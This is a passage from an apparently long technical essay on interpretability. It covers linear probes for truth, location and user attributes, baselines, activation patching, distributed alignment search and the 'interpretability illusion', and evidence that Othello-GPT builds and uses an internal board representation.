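Llama-2 also has geographical information below the level of countries. When Barenholtz removed everything that a weighted sum could predict from a place's country, a new probe could still partly order the places within each country from south to north, with a correlation of 0.55. Llama-2's typical error was also much smaller than that of the article vectors, at 758 kilometres compared with 2,448. But the evidence for a single coordinate system that covers the world is weak.

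### Truth, users and emotions

Language models may also represent whether a statement is true. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement often worked on another. As a baseline, Garg predicted whether each statement was true from its words and letter sequences alone. This gave 97–99% accuracy for statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a high probe score on those statements is little evidence that the model represents truth.

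Transfer between topics is far better evidence. Garg trained a wording-only predictor on the number comparisons and tested it on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. Its accuracy was 0.49, about chance. Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 0.97 on the same transfer, for a U of 0.94. The probes had therefore found something in the activations, other than the wording, that applied to both numbers and translations.

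However, the choice of training examples matters a great deal. When the probe for the 13-billion-weight Llama-2 was trained only on "larger than" statements, it classified just 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so the probe had apparently found something like whether the first number was larger, which goes with truth in "larger than" statements and with falsehood in "smaller than" statements. The successful probe was trained on both sets, where the order of the numbers alone does not predict truth.

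Garg's results on user attributes are less favourable. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, and reported accuracies of 0.94–0.98. Garg's predictors, which used only the wording of the conversations, reached 0.92–0.98. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with particular attributes, so the text was full of clues to those attributes. When Garg trained the predictors on one model's conversations and tested them on another's, accuracy fell to 0.76–0.90, which suggests that some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote them. Llama-2-Chat may still represent these attributes, but testing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal them.

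A probe for a concept may be detecting related vocabulary, even in texts that never name the concept. In a 2026 study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers had stories written without the name of the emotion or any direct synonym. Barenholtz used static word vectors to classify similar stories about twelve emotions and got 41–51% right, compared with 8% for uniform guessing. A story about grief tends to use words associated with grief even if the word itself never appears. Some researchers now require a probe to beat a word-based baseline by a minimum margin. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), for example, one of the probes has to beat a predictor based on word counts by at least ten percentage points.

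### What a low score means

A low score is just as easy to misread, because it shows only that one probe failed on one set of activations with one set of labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports results from two kinds of probe used to predict which answer DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, would eventually give to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, only slightly better than chance. An attention probe, which learns which positions in the text to draw on, was right 87.98% of the time. A researcher who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the activations contained almost no information about the eventual answer.

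The paper argues that the attention probe reads the answer rather than working it out, because one trained on random labels predicted the real answers no better than chance. This check is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's, which tested whether a probe could learn the random labels themselves. Even a very powerful probe would fail to predict real answers after learning random ones.

A probe's results also depend on where the researcher looks. Gurnee and Tegmark found that putting ten random tokens before a name made its location or date noticeably harder to decode. For newspaper headlines, they got better results by probing a full stop added after the headline than by probing its last word. The choice of labels can matter even more. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe does much better if the labels describe each disc as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white. Sharkey,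 Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that probing can find only concepts that someone has already thought of and defined well enough to label.

Sometimes a probe scores lower because the data are less informative. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for how precise the studies were as a group. On new data with noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The highest achievable R² also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier results contained less information about the answer. The share of the headroom that the probe recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%, so the drop in R² is not evidence that the model's representation had deteriorated.

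### Information that the model does not use

A probe can pass all these checks and still find something that plays no part in the model's behaviour. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks learned from ordinary sentence pairs, and others only from pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense could not help the second group because it never varied, yet probes for tense did almost equally well on both groups. For one type of network, probe accuracy was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training, while guessing would give 50%.

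Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to 63.8% and 63.1%. Both were still above chance, and the networks whose task did not require tense encoded it about as well as those whose task did.

Ravichander and colleagues then built a task in which the irrelevant feature was pure noise. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect from the activations, well above chance, whether a string contained a "c". Smaller networks kept less of this information. Training apparently puts little pressure on a network with spare capacity to discard information, so a probe will often find features that the network does not use.

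A high probe score therefore shows that the information is easy to extract and supports step 2 of the original inference, but it doesn't establish step 3. Sharkey and colleagues recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter, and testing those hypotheses by other means.

Gurnee and Tegmark accept that their probes don't show whether Llama-2 uses the information the probes decode, so they looked for further evidence. They found individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's and that responded strongly to a place's location or an event's date. Holding one of the date neurons at different values changed the model's prediction of when a famous song, film or book had come out. Zhang, in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, ran a similar test on two networks that predict how the video games Breakout and Pong will unfold.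 Linear probes could read the positions of objects from the activations, and shifting the activations in the directions the probes had found changed the networks' predictions to match.

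## Changing the internal state to test whether it is used

To find out whether a network uses the information that a probe reads, researchers change some activations partway through a run, let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the output changes as it would if the feature had changed. Yetman expects that, in practice, we will need tests like this to learn whether a system can use the information in one of its states.

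Imagine a small network that reads a story about a lamp, then a question, either "Is the lamp on?" or "Is the lamp off?", and answers yes or no. Let x be 1 if the lamp ends up on and −1 if it ends up off. At a middle layer, the network holds three numbers about the story:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

The later layers calculate 2h₂ + h₃, treat a positive result as "on" and a negative one as "off", and then answer the question. So h₃ does all the work. Nothing reads h₁, although it matches the lamp perfectly, and h₂ could affect the answer but is always 0. The arithmetic comes from a toy network that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

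### Shifting, swapping and removing

Suppose the lamp is on and a researcher tries to change that inside the network:

| Intervention | New state | 2h₂ + h₃ | Lamp treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | On |
| Change h₁ to −1 | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | On |
| Shift along (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 | Off |
| Copy h₃ from a lamp-off story | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | Off |
| Remove the lamp information | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Neither |

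The simplest method is to shift the activations along a probe's direction until the probe's output changes. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights would give h₁ and h₃ equal weight, so its direction is (1, 0, 1). Shifting the activations along this direction produces the state of a lamp-off story, and the network's answers change to match, as we would expect if the network represents the lamp.

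But a probe that read only h₁ would be just as accurate, and shifting along its direction would do nothing. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the same possibility for Othello-GPT, which might represent the board while a probe reads it from information the model doesn't use. A shift that has no effect is therefore evidence that the network doesn't use that direction, but the network may still represent the feature elsewhere. A shift that changes the answer can also be misleading, because a big enough shift might just make the network output "no" more often. The second question tests for this. If the shift has changed the network's representation of the lamp from on to off, the answer to "Is the lamp off?" should change from no to yes.

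In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on a lamp-off story, saves some activations, and copies them into a run on a lamp-on story. The network produces the inserted values itself, so the researcher doesn't have to choose how large a change to make. But copying the whole residual stream at every position would make the later layers give the first run's answer, whether or not the network represents anything about lamps. Copying h₃ alone is a much better test, provided that the two stories differ only in the lamp. If the lamp-off story were also set in a different room, the copied numbers might carry that difference instead.

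*Amnesic Probing* (2020) presents the third method, which is to erase a property from a model's activations and measure how the model's predictions change. It tests parts of speech and other properties and, like Ravichander and colleagues, finds that models don't always use what a probe can read. In the lamp network, if we erase every direction from which a weighted sum could recover the lamp, the activations become (0, 0, 0) and the network can no longer do better than chance.

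Performance could also drop because the erasure damaged something else the network uses. If most lamp-on stories take place at night, erasing the lamp information will also erase much of the network's information about the time of day. Erasing the same number of random directions gives some idea of how much general damage to expect. If performance doesn't drop, the network might still be using lamp information in a non-linear form that the erasure missed.

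### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction extends the swapping test to a whole algorithm. For the lamp, the algorithm might set a variable L to "on" or "off", then compare L with the question. A researcher who thinks the network works this way picks a part of the network to match L. For the match to hold, swapping that part between two runs must change the network's output exactly as swapping L would change the algorithm's.

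The best pairs of runs are those where the algorithm predicts that the swap will produce an answer neither run gave. Take a lamp-on story with the question "Is the lamp on?" and a lamp-off story with "Is the lamp off?". Both answers are yes. If we move L from the second run into the first, the algorithm answers "Is the lamp on?" for a lamp that is off, so its answer is no. If the network also answers no, the swap can't have worked by carrying over the second run's answer. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. Swapping h₃ scores 100%, while swapping h₁ fails whenever the answer should change.

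A real network may spread a variable over thousands of activations. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for the variable by rotating the activations into new coordinates and assigning some of these to it. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until swaps give the algorithm's answers as often as possible. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of the method, say that an accuracy of 100% makes the algorithm a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions they tested. This claim is narrower than saying that the network normally works this way.

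### States the network never enters

Only two states occur naturally in the lamp network, (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1). Copying h₃ alone produces (1, 0, −1), which no story produces. This does no harm here because nothing reads h₁. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping individual coordinates eventually creates unnatural states unless the natural ones fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. They also found that three common methods, including a version of DAS, moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution.

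Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. The third unit is never active on natural inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to the two class-B inputs makes the network classify both as A, as expected. For one of them, this happens only because the third unit becomes active, so the result does not show how the network normally recognises class A.

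Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping can have the same problem. In the lamp network, suppose we swap only the component along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The lamp-on state (1, 0, 1) becomes (0, −1, 1), and 2h₂ + h₃ is −1, so the network answers as if the lamp were off. The interchange accuracy is 100%, even on the pairs where both original answers were yes. The swap takes the difference between the stories from h₁, which the rest of the network does not use, and changes the answer through h₂, which no story activates. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

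Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 does this partly by passing along a signal about which name came first, and that one feedforward layer along the signal's path contributes very little. They used DAS to find one direction for this signal inside that layer and another in the residual stream. They then measured how much swapping the value along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

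| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feedforward layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Removing a component that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of the feedforward direction's effect. Swapping the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

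Wu and colleagues reply that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% is a failure to find anything, and that the other measure exaggerates the effect. That measure counts a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a reduction of about 50%, though the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues think such a reduction is still large for one component, because three components with the same effect could change the answer.

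Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions would reject h₃, the direction the network actually uses. They remove the part of h₃ that the output weights ignore, and calculate that swapping along the rest has only 20% of the original effect. But this result depends on not rescaling the remaining vector. If we rescale it to length one, as they note that Makelov and colleagues' code does, the swap has its full effect. The same is true of the illusory direction, because what remains of both directions points along (0, 2, 1). So the test can't distinguish the real direction from the illusory one in the toy network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where a feedforward layer outputs 768 numbers instead of one, but it shouldn't be the only evidence.

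Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same. Switching the pathways off showed which interventions relied on them. When the task was to choose "he" or "she" and the pathways made individual neurons behave abnormally, 81–100% of DAS's successes came mostly through the planted pathways. When the task was to match a verb to its subject, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2, where the model's own signal was strong, but as high as 76% in a larger model. DAS seems to use either the planted pathway or the model's own signal, depending on which is easier to exploit.

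On the pronoun task, successes that relied on a planted pathway were typically closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, so measuring how far the edited activations are from natural ones is not a reliable way to catch these cases. Liu and Chen got better results from a check on the later layers, in which they held each neuron within the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared.

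In unmodified models, this check flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions. The main exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the most obvious directions, where the check flagged about 30% of successes on verbs in Qwen2.5-7B. This is fairly reassuring about the standard methods, but the check missed almost all the planted cases where only the combination of neurons was unusual, catching at most 2.6% of them. It caught 80–94% of the planted cases where individual neurons left their normal range.

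### Maps that can match anything

DAS normally uses a rotation, which is linear. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and a network might well encode a variable non-linearly. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map between network and algorithm can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

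- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes the second assumption reasonable for transformers. Because the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can in effect identify both stories, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and insert activations that produce that answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

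The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data, so they tried to learn one on the task with two names. Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a complex map, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia language models with random weights. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task, even though these violate the fifth assumption. With a linear map, it came close to a perfect match only on a fully trained model, and the map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did.

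So we have to choose between linear maps, which may miss a real variable, and powerful ones, which may appear to find one that isn't there. Researchers had the same problem with probes, and intervening doesn't remove it. Sutter and colleagues have no general rule for choosing, but testing the map on content that wasn't in its training data is a useful check. Their complex maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the names were new too. A map that had found a general variable for the order of the names should have worked in both cases.

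### Circularity and spare copies

Richens and colleagues raise a different objection when they warn about circular reasoning. They think that requiring an agent's behaviour to change consistently when researchers edit its internal state amounts to assuming that the agent performs well under interventions. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of interventions must already have a causal model.

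I don't think this makes the experiments circular, because the experimenter doesn't have to assume that the network will respond consistently, and editing h₁ shows that it may not. The objection is stronger when a method like DAS searches for the edit that gives the most consistent behaviour and the researcher then presents that consistency as a discovery. The objection is also a good reason not to make consistency part of the definition of a world model, since an agent could have an accurate model and still respond badly to edits that put it in states it has never encountered.

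Interventions can also miss a representation because the network has several copies of it. If the lamp network kept three copies of x and used the majority value, changing any one of them would have no effect. Language models can also have backup components that are normally inactive but take over when a researcher disables the main ones. A signal may also need several components at once. Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in individual attention heads, which carry out attention in parallel within a layer. Each head in the crucial layer gave an interchange accuracy of 0%, while the layer's combined attention output gave about 48%. Researchers should therefore try changing all the likely copies together before concluding that a network doesn't use a feature.

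### What would be convincing

To show that a real network represents the lamp, a researcher should find the candidate state with a simple map on one set of stories, then test it on stories with new wording, rooms and characters. The researcher should predict the results of edits, including cases where the edited run must give an answer that neither original run gave. An edit should change every answer that depends on the lamp, such as whether someone in the room can read, and leave unrelated answers unchanged. Removing the state and any copies should leave the network unable to answer questions about the lamp.

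The same procedure should fail on a network with random weights, and edits of the same size in random directions should have little effect. The researcher should also check that the later layers behave much as they do on a real lamp-off story. This is hard to establish fully because Liu and Chen's check misses unusual combinations of normal activity. It also helps to trace which earlier components write the state and which later ones read it, as Makelov and colleagues did for their direction in the residual stream, because an edit might produce the right answer through a dormant pathway that the network doesn't use to answer ordinary questions.

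## Othello: a board that can be read and changed

Othello-GPT suits these tests because a short program can compute the true board after any list of moves, so researchers can check every reading against that board. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Players can trap discs along rows, columns and diagonals, and a player with no legal move misses a turn.

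Working out the colours takes some care. Suppose Black opens on C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. If White replies on C6, D5 turns white again, but if White replies on C4, it stays black. D5 can therefore change colour twice in two moves, although it appears in neither move.

The model has about 25 million weights in its eight layers. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares where players can place discs, and each square starts with a random vector, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5. Li and colleagues trained one version on the 20 million random games and another on about 112,000 human championship games. The results below are for models trained on random games unless stated otherwise.

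### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream after the latest move. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

| Network | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
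| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The stronger probe did far better on the trained networks, but it might have been working out the board from the list of moves. The untrained network helps test this, because its activations should normally contain the whole list too. The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong there, so training had made the board much easier to extract, though the probe might still have computed part of it.

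The championship model's board was harder to read, and its top choice of move was illegal 5.17% of the time. This may be because predicting strong moves doesn't require tracking every disc. But this model was also trained on less than a hundredth as many games, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues took a partial game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the square as the new colour, then let the model continue. They compared the N legal moves on the new board with the model's N most likely moves, and counted the legal moves missing from the model's list and the illegal moves in it.

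Across 1,000 cases, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it, both measured against the new board. In another 1,000 cases, no sequence of legal moves could produce the new board, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The model can't have seen such boards in training, so it can't have been recalling a game in which they occurred.

This is strong evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Each edit was chosen only to change the probe's output, and the probe was trained on the true boards without any information about the model's predictions. The search therefore could not directly select edits that produced the right moves, unlike the searches that led to Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

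The edits had to cover several layers. In one example, when Li and colleagues changed a disc in a single layer, the next layer changed it back, presumably using information from positions they hadn't edited. Editing the last position in every layer from the fourth onwards worked best. A researcher who had edited only one layer might have concluded that the model didn't use the board.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which discs matter for a particular prediction. They edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred move fell. In the model trained on random games, the important squares were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, as we would expect if it was predicting good moves rather than just legal ones.

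### The current player's point of view

Li and colleagues concluded from the poor linear results that the model encodes the board in an essentially non-linear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the choice of labels had caused the poor results. On the same model, a linear probe reached at most 75.0% accuracy when squares were labelled black, white or empty, but 99.6% when each disc was labelled as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

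A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when

m × t = 1

A weighted sum of m and t can't calculate their product, for the same reason that no weighted sum can show whether two coin tosses differ. The small neural network can, so it was probably calculating the product itself. Hewitt and Liang's worry about powerful probes therefore seems to have been partly right here, even though the probe had found something real.

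The relative labels also suit the task better. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each. A model that stores "mine" and "theirs" can use the same calculation on every turn.

Nanda and colleagues could then edit the board much more simply. To turn a disc from "theirs" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square, multiplied by a constant, to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier method worked about as well but needed a new search for every edit.

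This episode shows how step 4 of the inference can fail for a while. Researchers could have read the board with the simplest available tool, but the first to look had described it in terms that suited a person watching the game. Nanda and colleagues compare this with a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. The representation would seem non-linear to someone looking for distance but linear to someone looking for squared distance.

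### How much the flips add

A probe can get many squares right without any information about flips, because most of the empty squares are obvious and many discs never change colour. Garg tested a predictor that used only the square's position and the number of moves so far, and it was right 62% of the time. Adding whether anyone had played there in the last four moves, and a few similar details, raised this to 66%. The strongest predictor also used whether anyone had ever played on the square, by whom and how long ago. This gave it the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, and it was right 80% of the time.

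If this last predictor is the floor, the headroom comes from the flips. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves fully determine the board.

| Labels | Floor | Probe | Accuracy | Share of headroom, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | Linear | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | Neural network | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | Linear | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its score is no evidence that the model has computed the board state. The relative probe recovers 92% of the headroom, which is very good evidence that it has. Garg trained these probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, so more data might raise the scores. A predictor that guessed flips using a few rough rules would raise the floor and so lower U.

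The result also holds for other models and other rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained similar transformers on variants of the game. In one, only the outermost two trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. Linear probes could read the board in every variant. When a model had learned two games, the probe for ordinary Othello could edit the board of the other game almost as well as that game's own probe.

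Chawla and colleagues also trained a model on two versions of Othello that were identical except that one had scrambled square names. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. But rotating one set to match the other raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated the same way. So the model had arranged the two boards in the same way internally. This counts against the idea that the probes were only picking up which tokens tend to occur together.

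All these probes learn a separate set of directions for each square, so they don't show whether the model's representations of "mine" on different squares have anything in common. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) introduces a probe that represents squares and colours as separate concepts and then combines them. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained a probe of this kind on Othello-GPT. It got 99.2% of squares right, compared with 99.4% for the ordinary linear probe, and used 58% as many parameters. The directions for different squares therefore seem to share a good deal of structure.

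### How the model works out the board

Attention in the model's first layer gathers the squares already played. Nanda and colleagues found that, after this step, a linear probe could separate empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some attention heads attend only to every other move, so they gather one player's moves and not the other's.

The colours are harder to work out. A transformer can't keep a board and update it after each move for a whole game, as a person would. At each layer, attention can use only what the previous layer has computed at earlier positions. If the model finishes the board for move 20 in layer 5, the position for move 21 can't use that board until layer 6, and the position for move 22 can't use the updated version until layer 7. The model would soon run out of layers, while a game can last 60 moves. It therefore has to work out each board from the list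 of moves and from unfinished results at earlier positions.

Nanda and colleagues also found, rather surprisingly given this, that the activations linearly encode which discs the latest move flipped. When they subtracted this signal for one flipped disc, the model mostly chose moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. It made 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the edit. Someone updating the previous board would need a list of flipped discs, but the model can't be using the list to update the board move by move through the game.

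In 2024, a team of researchers who were trying to reverse-engineer the model proposed that it computes the board with a large collection of independent rules. Their best example was a neuron called L1N421, which is neuron 421 in layer 1, counting from layer 0. It applies roughly this rule:

If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

The rule fits a case where the opponent has just played A4 and trapped B4 and C4 against a disc on D4, so all four discs are now "theirs". An earlier neuron helps check that B4 is occupied, and suppresses L1N421 if it isn't.

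But the rule doesn't check who owns the discs on B4 and C4. If the move to A4 was legal because of a different line, those discs may still be "mine". When they are, the neuron pushes the model's representation of the board in the wrong direction, and the model takes more layers to reach the right answer. The team often saw the readings for a square rise and fall through the early layers, as we would expect if many fallible rules were adding up. The rule also applies only to this line of squares, so the model needs other rules for similar captures elsewhere on the board.

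The team found a similar arrangement in the later layers, which turn the board into legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each square. A typical pattern is an empty square, then an opposing disc, then one of the player's own discs, all in a line. The team found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns for a single move almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. (F1 is 1 only if the neuron is active exactly when one of its patterns is present.) In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns.

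Switching off these neurons had a small effect. In layers 3 to 6, it reduced the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. In the last layer, it raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons normally lower that move's probability. The team suggested that this helps the model give all legal moves the same probability, which is the best prediction when players choose at random.

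*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree that predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, the model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, its predictions became much less accurate, especially for neurons in layers 5 and 6.

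They also tested whether the neurons do what the trees describe. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that their trees linked to the first pattern. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of cases when only the first pattern was on the board, compared with 9.4% when only the second was. So the neurons matter more for the patterns they are supposed to detect. But in the remaining 71.3% of first-pattern cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the model must have other ways of finding it, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

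Some evidence also suggests that local rules don't account for all of the model's computation. Singh and colleagues report that in 2025 Maar identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to another across the whole board, and that these circuits are explicitly not rule-based. The 2024 team could not exclude a single compact algorithm running alongside the rules. The limit on the number of layers rules out the most obvious algorithm, a complete update after every move, but another short method could exist. Most likely, the model uses a mixture of methods, with local rules accounting for a large part of the computation.

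### Heuristics that produce a representation

The 2024 findings don't refute the earlier ones, although people sometimes present the bag of heuristics as an alternative to a world model. The earlier probes and edits show that the model has an internal record of the board and uses it to choose moves. The 2024 studies of neurons are about how the model fills in and uses that record.

The rule in L1N421 is a heuristic for computing who owns three particular discs. Its output goes into the same board record as the outputs of many other rules, and pattern neurons in later layers can read the total regardless of which rules produced it. So if we change one disc in the record, every later rule that involves that disc responds, even when the resulting board is impossible. The record meets Yetman's conditions for a representation, even if the process that creates it is untidy.

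A bag of heuristics would be a real alternative to an internal board if its rules went directly from the list of moves to the legal moves without one. A researcher could then find many useful neurons but no single place where changing a disc changed all the predictions that depend on it. Its rules might look as crude as those in neuron L1N421, so finding crude rules doesn't tell us which kind of system we have.

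Othello-GPT may have some direct shortcuts too. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares could be read correctly with the earliest at which the model's predictions matched the full set of legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which shouldn't happen if the model always works out the board first. This became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when the researchers required only 90% of the squares to be read correctly, or only the discs that make each move legal.

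A likely explanation is that few squares are empty late in the game and most of them are legal moves, so a simple rule about an empty square and its neighbours is often enough. The model still uses the board at this stage, though. When Nanda and colleagues edited discs after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11, about as low as in their main experiment. The model might make a rough guess with simple rules and then refine it using the board, or it might run two methods side by side. Either way, whether its behaviour depends on the represented board can vary between stages of the game, and even between layers.

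### Discs that don't affect the next move

Many discs don't affect which moves are legal next. For example, changing the colour of a disc deep inside a group may leave the legal moves unchanged. A model trained only to predict the next move might therefore seem not to need to track such discs.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a disc useful if flipping it would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. In a smaller, six-layer Othello model, they found that linear probes read useful discs better than useless ones in every layer, and that the gap grew in later layers. But the probes still read useless discs better than chance.

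To explain both results, they looked at the gradient, the calculation in training that determines how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Consider how the model encodes one disc after move 20. The gradient can affect this in three ways:

- **Direct learning.** An error in predicting move 21 leads to a change in how the model encodes the disc after move 20. This helps only if the disc affects which moves are legal at that point.
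- **Pre-caching.** Later positions can fetch the encoding through attention. An error in predicting move 30 can therefore also change how the model encodes the disc after move 20, even if the disc was irrelevant to move 21.
- **Circuit sharing.** The model uses the same weights at every position. If the disc on that square often matters at other points in the game, training will develop a way of encoding it there, and the same weights will then encode it after move 20 as well.

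Rofin and colleagues first tested these ideas on a simpler task. The model read ten random tokens and then had to output the most common token so far. During the first ten tokens, the running count did not help the model predict the next token. Models trained without pre-caching or circuit sharing represented the most common token least reliably during this phase, and allowing either one improved the representation.

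For Othello, the researchers trained the model once and fitted their probes. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and the same games in the same order, and measured how much each part of the gradient moved the encoding towards its final form. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the total contributions, where a positive number means that the encoding moved closer:

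| Part of the gradient | Useful discs | Useless discs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning clearly helps with useful discs and has no detectable effect on useless ones, which fits the difference in how well the probes read them. The other two paths, mainly circuit sharing, still help with useless discs. The evidence is limited to one training run and 16 central squares. The researchers also didn't retrain the Othello model with each path blocked, although they did this for the simpler task. But this account is plausible, and it may explain why other researchers who tested coherence found the model's board fragile when different boards allow the same next moves.

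We shouldn't expect reliable behaviour to produce a uniformly accurate representation of the world. The model predicts legal moves almost perfectly but encodes some discs less accurately than others, often the ones that don't affect its next prediction. A researcher who wants to read something else from the board, such as who is winning, would need all the discs to be encoded accurately.

### Breaking the rules

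The board is a world model in that it records the current state of the game. Cao and colleagues asked whether Othello-GPT also follows the rules by which that state changes. They compared pairs of legal moves that the same player could make from the same position, where one move flipped a particular disc and the other didn't. Across 1,000 pairs, the probe's reading of that disc differed by 13.98 on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of "mine" against "theirs" changed by a factor of about a million. The internal board therefore responds strongly to the flip itself, not just to the stage of the game.

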